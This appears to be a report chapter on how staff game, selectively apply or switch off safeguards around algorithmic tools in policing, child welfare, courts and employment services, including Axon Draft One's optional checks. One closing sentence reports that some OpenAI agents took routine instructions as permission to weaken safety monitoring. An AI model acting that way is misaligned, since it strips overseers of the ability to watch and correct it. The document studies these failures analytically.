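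The ACLU doubts that making an ineffective voluntary measure mandatory will improve it. This objection is too sweeping, since a code becomes a different safeguard when somebody checks it. The ACLU's objection to the audit tool is stronger. Arrests show that the tool finds some misuse, but nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool could be catching 95% of them or 5%. The ACLU wants an independent evaluation.

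The result will depend heavily on the reviewers. The Institute for Justice (2026), drawing on its Norfolk lawsuit, argues that understaffed auditors cannot review the records effectively. A department that promised to review every nationwide search of its cameras would have around 150,000 to check each week, according to *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, from the campaign site Have I Been Flocked. At ten seconds each, that would take more than 400 hours, a full week's work for ten people. Automated flags would make the task manageable, but reviewers would probably not read the searches that weren't flagged.

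The most extreme cases should be easy for software to detect. The Institute for Justice lists a Texas officer accused of searching more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. A Louisiana deputy searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, and the sheriff's office fired him only after a reporter asked about it. A single search made out of curiosity and entered under a plausible case code would be much harder to detect.

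### How Polish job counsellors shaped a score

Counsellors in Poland's public employment offices had considerable influence over the data entered into an algorithm but rarely corrected its results. Between 2014 and 2019, the offices used a questionnaire of 24 questions to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". The computer filled in eight answers from existing records and the counsellor entered the other 16. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and that a higher total supposedly meant the person was less employable. People with more than 22 points went into the second profile, which had the widest choice of training and subsidies. Those with more than 59 went into the third, and in practice most of them got no such help, though they kept free health insurance without having to look for work.

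A single answer could decide which profile someone was given. People who said they had no chance of finding work and that the office should find it for them scored 7 points, while those who said they had a chance but needed support scored 0. Someone with 55 points from the other questions would be placed in the third profile or the second, depending on which answer the counsellor ticked. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers so that unemployed people could not cheat, but this also prevented unemployed people from correcting a wrong answer, and they had no right of appeal.

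In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how counsellors arrived at the answers. Some reworded the questions or steered the conversation, and some skipped questions because they thought they already knew the answer. The form offered 22 answers about what made it hard to take up work, but did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main difficulty seemed to be the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors had little time to do better. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question they had to ask.

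Much of this was not gaming, because a counsellor who ticks the nearest answer when the right one is missing is doing the best the form allows. A counsellor is gaming the form when they have a profile in mind and pick the answers that lead to it. The stored answers could look the same in both cases.

Counsellors could also disagree officially by overriding the profile, but they had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They overrode only 0.58% of profiles. About half of the staff made no corrections in the first six months, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"). The researchers also surveyed one counsellor in each of 190 offices in 2019. When a result seemed wrong, 58% said they always or usually corrected it, and 33% said they always or usually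 left it unchanged. Overrides had probably become more common by then, though respondents may have exaggerated how often they made them.

Counsellors rarely overrode the algorithm, but *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of it and had ways of working around it without openly correcting it. Adjusting an answer during the interview took almost no extra time and needed no explanation, while an override took time and could attract the ministry's attention. Removing the typed justification might not have been enough, since *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identified four kinds of factor that affected oversight, relating to policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology.

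### Making homeless clients fit the criteria

Outreach workers who help homeless people find housing also shape information to suit decision-makers. *Fitting Stories* (2018), an ethnographic study, describes how they adapt a client's life story, and the evidence for it, to match an agency's criteria. They negotiate the story with the client and then present it to the agency. They sometimes bend the letter of a rule to serve what they consider its spirit.

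That study is about eligibility criteria in general, but vulnerability scores create a similar temptation. Many American communities have used scored questionnaires to rank homeless people for housing. The best known, the VI-SPDAT, asks about things like health, drug use and time spent homeless, and a higher score generally means higher priority. Clients report most of the answers themselves, so a worker who knows what raises the score could coach a client or interpret a vague answer generously. *Fitting Stories* gives good reason to expect this but does not estimate how often it happens.

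A score that rises at a second interview doesn't prove gaming. People may not tell a stranger about addiction or abuse, so a worker who asks again after gaining their trust may get a higher, more accurate score.

### Foster-care scores that set payments

The clearest account of staff gaming a score is Saxena and Guha's *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Over two years, they observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff at an agency in the American Midwest. Caseworkers there used a 104-item assessment called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). Its designers intended it to help professionals share information about a child and plan care, but the state had since turned it into an algorithm that recommended mental health services, set the level of foster care and calculated the foster parents' payment. The more serious a child's needs appeared, the higher the payment.

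Caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to raise the payments to foster parents. Good foster homes were scarce, the basic rate was low, and a child whose placement broke down would have to move again. Some foster parents also pushed for more. A supervisor explained that a family who had received $1,500 for one child would treat that as their standard rate and demand it for the next. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise the payment without attracting attention.

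Staff also changed scores for reasons unrelated to money. When the algorithm recommended a residential centre and none had room, they changed the scores so that the child could go to a group home or foster family, even one poorly equipped for the child's needs.

The payment formula also penalised success, because staff repeated the assessment every six months and the payment fell if a child's behaviour had improved. One supervisor said that foster parents who put great effort into a child's life could get half as much as those who put in none. The agency's data specialists described cases in which the payments kept rising, although policymakers had expected costs to fall as children recovered.

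These interviews come from one agency, and only two of the 20 people interviewed were case managers, who work directly with families, so much of the evidence comes from supervisors and specialists describing what others did. But an earlier study cited by Saxena and Guha also suggests that incentives affect CANS scores. Clinicians, who earned money from treating the needs they found, were more likely to identify needs than caseworkers, for whom each need meant more work. The clinicians' medical training may explain part of the difference.

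### How false entries spread

An inflated score first affects the child it describes. Saxena and Guha found that some children were going to therapy they did not need. The agency also keeps the score, and other people later rely on it. Suppose an agency has 200 children with severe needs, and caseworkers record another 160 as severe to protect those children's placements. Suppose intensive therapy greatly helps half of the children with severe needs and no one else. An evaluator who examined all 360 would find that it had helped only 100 of them, or 28%, and might cut a programme that works for half of the children who need it.

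Retraining can carry the error into new cases. Child welfare agencies have trained algorithms on past assessments to make predictions about current families. If caseworkers inflated scores mostly for children in fragile placements, a model could learn to associate those placements with severe needs. It would then overestimate the needs of similar children even when a caseworker answered every question honestly. More data from the same offices under the same payment rules would not correct this.

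In Poland, the inaccurate answers also hid a fault in the form. If counsellors had overridden the profile and typed "homeless" each time, the ministry would have had a long list of cases the questionnaire didn't cover. But some counsellors ticked "too much competition" instead, so an analyst could conclude that these people mainly faced a crowded job market. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues judged the data on unemployed people unreliable and found that the designers had also misapplied the statistical model, so accurate answers alone would not have fixed the system.

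Audits that rely on gamed entries can give false reassurance. After the controversy over the Texas abortion search, Flock announced that it had audited all searches and found no credible case of police using its system to find vulnerable women seeking healthcare. As the ACLU points out, such an audit can find only the searches that officers logged as about abortion. Software that looks for unusual behaviour could also miss vague entries. When officers enter only "investigation" for one search in seven, that reason is normal, and a tool that learned from past searches might never flag it.

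Where places are limited, gaming also harms people whose records are accurate. If 50 homes go to the 50 people with the highest scores, a worker who moves a client from 51st to 40th pushes someone else off the list. That person may have greater needs but a worker who reported them accurately. Other workers then have a reason to inflate their clients' scores too, and those who refuse put their clients at a disadvantage.

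### The staff's defence

Many staff who adjust scores believe they are correcting a tool that misses needs they can see. CANS covers only the previous 30 days of a child's behaviour. A consultant at the agency described a child who became severely ill every holiday season, when one foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. Staff knew this was coming but had nowhere to record it, so they edited the scores in advance. In an argument that resembles Lipsky's, a program director told Saxena and Guha that CANS is in effect a policy, and that staff "bend it however necessary to make it work for the people". She did not consider this gaming, because by that standard staff would be gaming every policy.

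Saxena and Guha are sympathetic to the practice and partly describe it as "repair work", the extra labour of making a faulty system function. This defence is convincing in the case of the child who was ill every year, because the staff knew something important that the questionnaire could not record. But an accurate correction can produce the same score as an inflated payment, so someone reviewing the scores later could not distinguish this child from one whose foster parents had demanded their usual rate. The help a family gets also depends on whether its caseworker is willing to bend the rules.

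The defence does not cover an officer who types "hehehe" to get past a filter, because that entry corrects nothing. It is also weaker where staff have an official way to disagree, although in Poland the ministry had made that option unattractive. An institution that wants honest scores could let staff record a need the form leaves out and adjust the result openly, and make this as easy as changing an answer.

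It could also stop using the assessment to set payments to foster parents. The agency in Saxena and Guha's study had built a second tool, 7ei, which teams used in meetings to discuss a child's trauma and track progress in seven areas. 7ei did not set payments, and staff were much more willing to use it. Saxena and Guha attribute this to its basis in social work practice and to the agency's investment in training, but the lack of a financial reward for high scores probably helped too. The state would still have to decide how much to pay foster parents, and caseworkers could come under pressure to inflate whatever measure it used instead.

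## Following scores and rules in some cases and not others

Caseworkers who inflate a child's score change what the system recommends. Other staff leave the score alone and decide case by case whether to act on it. Many AI scores are only advisory, so ignoring one often breaks no rule. Ignoring a score becomes selective application when staff do it for a reason outside the policy, such as a defendant's race or fear of bad press.

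### How caseworkers in Douglas County used a risk score

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had recently introduced software that scored each child from 1 to 20, based on past child welfare and benefits records. The score predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, compared with 35% for those who scored 20.

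The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Those teams had to discuss the report first, then look at the score and take it into account in their final decision. This order should reduce automation bias, but it also means staff see the score when they have largely made up their minds.

When the score supported the team's decision, caseworkers noted this and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues saw nobody question it. Staff paid little attention to scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another considered such scores useless. The team had to either investigate the report or close it, and a middling score gave them no reason to prefer either choice. The screen also showed the removal rate for each score, which teams could have used to set a cut-off, but they discussed only the score.

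When a score contradicted their judgment, caseworkers usually explained it away. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular problems such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did not use anything in the current report. But a tool that relies too heavily on history is also unreliable when its score matches the team's judgment, and staff raised the objection only when it didn't. They were also partly guessing about what the tool used. Some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records.

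A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a team that had planned to close a report of physical abuse saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some cuts it could not explain. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to contact colleagues who were already reviewing the same child. Only some of the teams had access to the scores, so there were fewer than 207 opportunities for this to happen. But Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions.

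The caseworkers generally followed the procedure for consulting the tool, and the researchers found no principled resistance to it and no sign that staff considered it a threat to their authority. The study covers one county soon after the tool arrived, and the staff knew that researchers were recording them. Even so, the transcripts are better evidence than interviews would be, because they capture what caseworkers said while deciding, almost none of which would appear in a log showing that a team had opened the score.

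### Better decisions without obedience

A tool can still help staff who do not follow its recommendations. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar score with child protection teams elsewhere in Colorado. Teams could consult the score for some reported families but not others, and were free to ignore it. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

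Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The teams chose better which families to visit, though they investigated about the same share of families as before and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to information it did not contain, such as a recent change in a family with a long history. The score predicted how much danger a child was in, while staff may also have considered whether another investigation would help.

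Grimon and Mills estimated that staff using the score did better than they would have under a rule requiring them to investigate every child above a set score. This estimate relies on statistical modelling because the agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone. The trial's main result does not depend on the estimate. If the agency had judged the tool by how often staff agreed with it, it could have concluded that the tool was failing even though its use was protecting children.

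### Departures that corrected a faulty score

Staff may also depart from a score because it is wrong, as call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did in a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The workers used a tool's score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. After the tool launched in August 2016, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some details of families' histories. The researchers compared the scores workers saw with those the tool should have shown.

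Workers treated a wrong 13 differently from a correct 13, so they were not following the score blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

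Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool flagged children with a very high predicted risk of removal from home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close those reports. They sent 66% of the flagged reports for investigation, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Not all of these decisions were necessarily errors, because some of these families may have needed a visit for other reasons. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later paper with the same main title as the 2020 study, found a slight tendency towards automation bias where closing a report required approval.

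The workers had other information about each family, and they had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Their successors may not have that advantage. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior staff who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. As senior staff leave, an agency could lose the protection their judgment provides without changing any rule. Its records would show closer agreement with the score, which managers might mistake for an improvement.

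In Allegheny County, staff overrides of the tool acted as a safeguard. Rules that discourage all overrides may prevent these protective ones as well as the unjustified ones. In Poland, for example, job counsellors had to type a justification for an override, which helped keep overrides at 0.58%.

### Why judges ignore risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithms in practice* (2017), by Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, compares how courts and newsrooms use algorithms. In both, she found that staff didn't use the tools as managers intended. They limited the tools' effect by delaying or avoiding their use, gaming them and criticising them openly. A former prosecutor told Christin that the tools' output was "only as good as the input", according to Stanford News' *Stanford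 scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017).

In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) found similar resistance in a police department and a criminal court. Staff feared that predictive software would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. Some dragged their feet and obscured the data. Brayne and Christin conclude that such software doesn't remove discretion but moves it to less visible parts of an organisation. In Schwarting and Ulbricht's account, discretion also became hard to see because judges played down the score and kept it apart from their legal reasoning. A ruling might therefore not reveal whether the score had influenced it.

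Staff can also ignore a tool for mundane reasons. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in Pennsylvania, where courts had begun using a sentencing tool in July 2020. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it changing a decision. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had decided not to show judges the score. If the defendant's risk was low or high, the form displayed only the words "Additional Information", meaning the judge should consider ordering a background report. Judges already had habits for when to order these reports, and nearly half found them unhelpful.

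Several judges did not know where the recommendation appeared. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe that their county used the tool. Pruss found that distrust of algorithms was usually a secondary reason for ignoring the tool, and that some of its critics liked other risk tools. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, but those who did were probably more interested in such tools than their colleagues. The commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

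The judges ignored the tool for nearly everyone, so this is non-use rather than selective application, and the two need different responses. Pennsylvania could redesign or abandon the tool, and in the meantime the tool would at least not lead judges to treat defendants with similar cases differently.

### When judges cite the score

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, found judges who made more use of their tools. He interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts about the hearings that decide whether a defendant stays in jail before trial. These hearings typically last about five minutes. One judge admitted relying on the score when there was no time to read the file. Another found very high and very low scores useful but not the ones in between, much like the caseworkers in Douglas County.

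Some departures from the scores had a clear basis in the case. One judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing 0.1 grams of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a defendant with a low score who was accused of battery with a high-capacity firearm. The firearm was relevant, but the tool's scores did not account for weapons.

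Judges also used the score tactically. One judge said that it sometimes provided a justification for releasing someone the victim wanted locked up. In hearings, judges cited the score when it was politically helpful and otherwise announced their decision "despite" it. If a judge releases a defendant who then hurts someone, the case may make the news, but detaining a harmless person draws no similar scrutiny. A judge who wants to avoid criticism therefore has more reason to ignore a low score than a high one.

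Interviews cannot establish how often this happens, but Esthappan cites a statistical study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that found a similar pattern. After a prominent local event, such as the arrest of a released defendant for a violent crime, judges were more likely to impose harsher conditions than the score suggested. The defendant in court had no connection with that crime, so it is hard to see how a policy could allow it as a reason for harsher conditions.

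### Overrides and the defendant's race

In Kentucky, a pretrial risk tool was supposed to reduce the use of bail. Pruss cites research by Alex Albright, who found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool widened the racial gap in releases.

Differences between counties also contributed. Fogliato and colleagues explain that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. This can create a racial gap in release rates even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black low-risk defendants, and its judges release 80% of each group. A second county has 500 of each and releases 60%. Across both counties, judges release about 73% of the white defendants and 63% of the Black defendants. Training individual judges to avoid bias would not close that gap,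 because it comes from the difference between counties. Kentucky had both this difference between counties and unequal treatment by individual judges.

Pruss reports that judges in Virginia, who could depart from the risk tool's recommendations, sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. But the same discretion also helped young people, who would otherwise have received longer sentences because the tool treated youth as a risk.

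Discretion does not always increase disparities. In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in how often hotline workers overrode the tool for different racial or socioeconomic groups. The gaps between groups were substantially smaller than if the algorithm had decided alone. Findings from one courthouse or agency do not reliably apply to others.

### Experiments on advice that fits a stereotype

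Court records cannot easily show why a judge followed one score and not another, but experiments can vary the person's group while keeping the rest of the case the same. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did this in the Netherlands, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*. They gave participants a staffing decision about teachers and a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They tested whether people trusted the algorithm too much, and whether they showed "selective adherence", meaning they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype.

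Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert. In the second of the three experiments, they were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a negative stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, but whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference. This suggests that people are prejudiced in how they use advice generally, and that replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not have solved the problem.

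The third experiment, with civil servants, did not find the effect. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination at the time, or the earlier result may not apply to professionals. One positive and one null result do not establish that selective adherence is common among public employees, but they give institutions a reason to test for it, and the Kentucky findings suggest where to look.

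People also often reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were better at resisting bad advice but did not seem readier to accept good advice. Training staff only to be sceptical of AI may therefore reduce one kind of error without reducing the other.

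### Police and the rule on corroborating face matches

Staff can apply a rule selectively too. Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the people who look most like the suspect. Police policies typically describe a match as a lead that detectives must corroborate before arresting anyone. The policy in St. Louis warns that results are "nonscientific" and that officers should not base any decision on them alone.

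According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), 15 police departments in 12 states arrested people after a facial recognition match, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this went against the department's own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

Post reporters used contracts, media reports and records requests to identify 75 departments that use the software. Forty of them shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. The 15 departments are 65% of those 23. Among all 40, the share could range from 38%, if the 17 departments with inadequate records all followed the rule, to 80%, if each broke it at least once. This range doesn't cover the departments that shared nothing or that the Post never identified. Clearview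 AI, which makes the software, has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools.

The 23 departments are not a random sample. Departments that keep detailed records may be more careful than the rest, so the true share could be higher. But the Post found some departments through media reports, so the sample may include too many with known problems.

The figure also counts departments rather than arrests. If every department made 50 arrests after a match and officers skipped corroboration in only 2% of them, about 64% of departments would have at least one uncorroborated arrest. The real rate may be much higher than 2%, and police in Florence, Kentucky, made four uncorroborated arrests. The investigation suggests that breaking the rule is widespread among departments, but it cannot establish what proportion of arrests break it.

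Some officers corroborated the match only in ways that added no independent evidence. They compared the two faces themselves or showed a witness a set of photographs that included the person the software had picked. The software picks someone because they resemble the suspect, so if that person is an innocent lookalike, the witness is likely to make the same mistake.

In St. Louis, detectives used a blurry image of a partly covered face to identify Christopher Gatlin as a suspect in an assault on a security guard. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. He first put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man, but picked Gatlin after a detective encouraged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail. A judge eventually ruled that the identification was inadmissible, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

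A more precise rule would be harder to apply selectively. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, and under a settlement with him, officers there can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU. These rules specify what does not count as corroboration, so a supervisor can check a warrant request against them.

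Even a precise rule may fail if officers do not know that it applies. Yu and Wessler describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother jailed for six months over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator told police in one county that facial recognition had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first case, so they may have assumed that ordinary detective work had produced her name. Yu and Wessler count 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, but the real number is unknown because police rarely have to disclose that they used facial recognition.

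### Telling justified discretion from bias

An institution can start to tell good judgement from bias by comparing many cases with the same score. If staff override low scores for one group far more often than for another, managers should find out why. The gap alone does not prove bias, because two people with the same score may differ in ways the tool did not measure, such as the firearm in the case Esthappan observed.

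The next step is to compare outcomes when staff followed the score with outcomes when they overrode it. If hotline workers often send low-scoring reports for investigation and investigators find serious problems in many of them, the workers probably have information that the tool lacks. The results from Allegheny County are persuasive partly for this reason.

This comparison has a selection problem, because the decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Investigators in Allegheny County could open cases only for families they visited, so if a worker closed a report, there was no visit and no finding. Similarly, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court cannot learn whether the defendant would have committed a crime on release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

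Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports with high scores, and 400 involve a serious problem. Staff close 200 reports and send 800 for investigation. If staff have good judgement, perhaps 20 of the closed reports involve a serious problem, and investigators find the other 380. If staff choose which reports to close at random, about 80 of the closed reports involve a serious problem, and investigators find 320. The agency sees only the percentage of investigations that found a problem, which is 47.5% in the first case and 40% in the second. Without knowing the original total of 400, it cannot tell from that percentage whether its staff have good judgement.

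The agency could find out whether staff have good judgement by investigating a random sample of the closed reports. In a sample of 50, it should expect about five serious problems if staff have good judgement and about 20 if they are guessing. However, investigators would visit some families whom staff had good reason to leave alone. Courts have less freedom to do this, because it would be wrong for a judge to release or detain people at random to test a colleague. Where a rota assigns cases, a court can instead compare strict judges with lenient ones, because the rota should give them similar defendants over time.

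Another solution is to use an outcome recorded for every case. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. These records miss any harm that does not lead to treatment, but they do not depend on the caseworker's decision. Outcomes recorded by the same system that made the decision are less reliable. An investigator may share the caseworker's prejudices, and arrest figures partly reflect where police patrol. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission changed its tool to predict reconviction instead of rearrest after critics raised the objection about arrests.

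A random sample can also help detect bias. If investigators found serious problems in 20% of the closed reports about white families but only 5% about Black families, staff had probably required more reassurance before closing a report about a Black family. These averages could still mislead if one group attracted more trivial reports, so reviewers would need to look closely at borderline cases, where a different standard would have changed the decision.

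To measure how often officers followed the corroboration rule for face matches, a police department would need a record of every search, including matches that detectives investigated and ruled out. Arrest files alone are not enough, because a detective who checks an alibi and drops the lead makes no arrest. The Post found that few departments keep records of their use of the software.

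## Switching safeguards off and working outside them

When a detective ignores the rule that a face match must be corroborated, the rule still exists and a supervisor can still enforce it. In other cases, the safeguard no longer applies to the work. A manager may change a setting so that a check no longer happens, and staff who carry on without it break no rule. Staff may also take the work to a tool or agency that the safeguard doesn't cover, and the institution's event log may not record it.

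### Britain's face-match threshold

British police can run face-recognition searches against about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns only photographs with a similarity score above a set threshold. A higher threshold excludes more innocent lookalikes, but also some true matches.

In September 2024, police chiefs learned from National Physical Laboratory tests that their facial recognition system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change the following month, according to documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial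 recognition technology*.

The forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council's lead for the database later told reporters that the council had not taken the decision lightly and wanted to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The council also reissued its training and guidance, according to DESIblitz, a British news site.

Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests. At that volume, the higher threshold would cut the number of searches that return a possible match from about 14,000 a month to 3,500. But the forces were counting all possible matches, whether they showed the suspect or a lookalike. To judge whether the change was worth it, they needed to know how many of the 10,500 lost results included the right person. At the setting police use, the algorithm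 found the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person's photograph was in the collection. The summary gives no equivalent figure for the higher threshold.

People outside the police bear the harm from the lower threshold. The laboratory found that false matches at certain settings were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a false match.

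The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, says it does not set the threshold. *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026), explained that a chief constable sets it for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The department's main defence is human review. A trained user and an investigating officer must each look at a possible match, treat it as intelligence and not evidence, and make further enquiries before acting.

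This defence weakened in November 2026. The police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and some made too few enquiries before acting on one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story. Inspectors found that officers relied too heavily on the results in only a small number of cases. Still, police chiefs had relaxed one safeguard and relied on a second to compensate, and some of the officers responsible for the second did not know what it required.

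Few outsiders knew enough to object at the time. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard more than a year later and called the delay "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use.

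The Home Office has chosen a replacement algorithm, made by Idemia, for a new national service. It initially expected police to test the system early in 2026. In late March, Jones said testing would take place "in the coming months" and that the results would inform decisions about a wider rollout. The government has committed £26 million to the service. In November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised an independent watchdog.

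The new algorithm may not end the argument, because its fairness still depends on the setting. In the laboratory's tests, it showed no statistically significant bias at some settings. If those settings also return fewer leads, the forces will have the same reason to complain as they did in 2024.

### Optional safeguards in Draft One

Police managers in the United States have made similar choices about Draft One, a report-writing tool from Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and drafts a report from the transcript. The officer is supposed to correct the draft and then sign it. Axon built in several safeguards but lets each department decide whether to use most of them.

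| Safeguard | What it does | How departments can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Mark missing details, which the officer must fill in or remove before submitting | Part of every draft |
| Planted errors | Add obvious mistakes that the officer must remove before submitting | Optional |
| Minimum edits | Require the officer to change a set amount of text | Optional, and a department can make it a recommendation |
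| Incident limits | Exclude felonies and arrests by default | A department can lift the limits |
| Disclosure line | States in the report that the officer used Draft One | Optional, unless state law requires it |
| Signed statement | Requires the officer to confirm having reviewed the report | A department can change the wording |

Axon's software for drafting police reports might plant an error, such as a sentence about a flying squirrel, to check that the officer is reading the draft. In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the ACLU, Stanley (2024) reports that Axon's chief executive admitted that, for this check, "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Axon executives also said that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" on serious incidents, and that most were using the tool for everything.

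Saving time is Draft One's main selling point, so managers have a reason to refuse checks that take time. Stanley cites a randomised trial in one department in which officers who used the tool wrote their reports no faster than those who didn't. If the tool saves so little time, a minimum-edit rule could easily cancel the gain. The planted errors would also catch only the least attentive officers, because an absurd detail such as a flying squirrel is much easier to spot than a sentence that turns a suspect's "yeah" into a confession.

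Turning off the disclosure line also makes AI-drafted reports much harder to find and check. EFF learned from police emails in Frederick, Colorado, that a sergeant had told Axon the department could find its AI-drafted reports while the automatic line was on, but not after it had turned the line off. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, also could not list theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which requires the line, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months with a keyword search. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) features the journalist Tekendra Parmar, who learned from government documents that many departments trying the tool were not disclosing its use.

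For an auditor, the most serious gap has been that Axon's Draft One did not keep the AI's first draft, as EFF found when it investigated in 2025. An Axon product manager had said in a public discussion that this was "by design", to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The log showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not whether the officer had changed the draft. If a report contained a false sentence, nobody could tell from the record whether the officer or the AI had written it.

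The signature is not a complete record of use either. Officers can copy up to half of a draft in short passages before the software asks them to sign, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). EFF found that Axon had told the Frederick police about a bug that let officers get past the review safeguards at least three times. The log does record changes to Draft One's settings, so an auditor can at least look for the day a manager turned a setting off.

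Axon replied to criticism of Draft One's transparency by saying that its safeguards make use of the tool "visible at every stage". According to its product page, officers must review and sign every report, and the software logs each use "without storing the draft itself". Another Axon executive argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF answers that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, has two authors. EFF has the better argument, because the camera's recording can show that a report is wrong, but only the first draft can show whether the officer or the software made the mistake.

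Some US states have begun to require such safeguards by law. Utah now requires AI-written police reports to carry a disclaimer and a statement that the officer checked them, according to EFF. Since 1 January 2026, California has required a disclosure on every page and made departments keep the original AI draft, according to the police news site Police1. Axon's May 2026 guide lists a report on the retention of original drafts, so the company seems to have added a way to keep them. Departments not covered by such a law can still choose not to keep this record.

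AI agents, like managers, can weaken a safeguard. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Why surveys of unapproved AI use disagree

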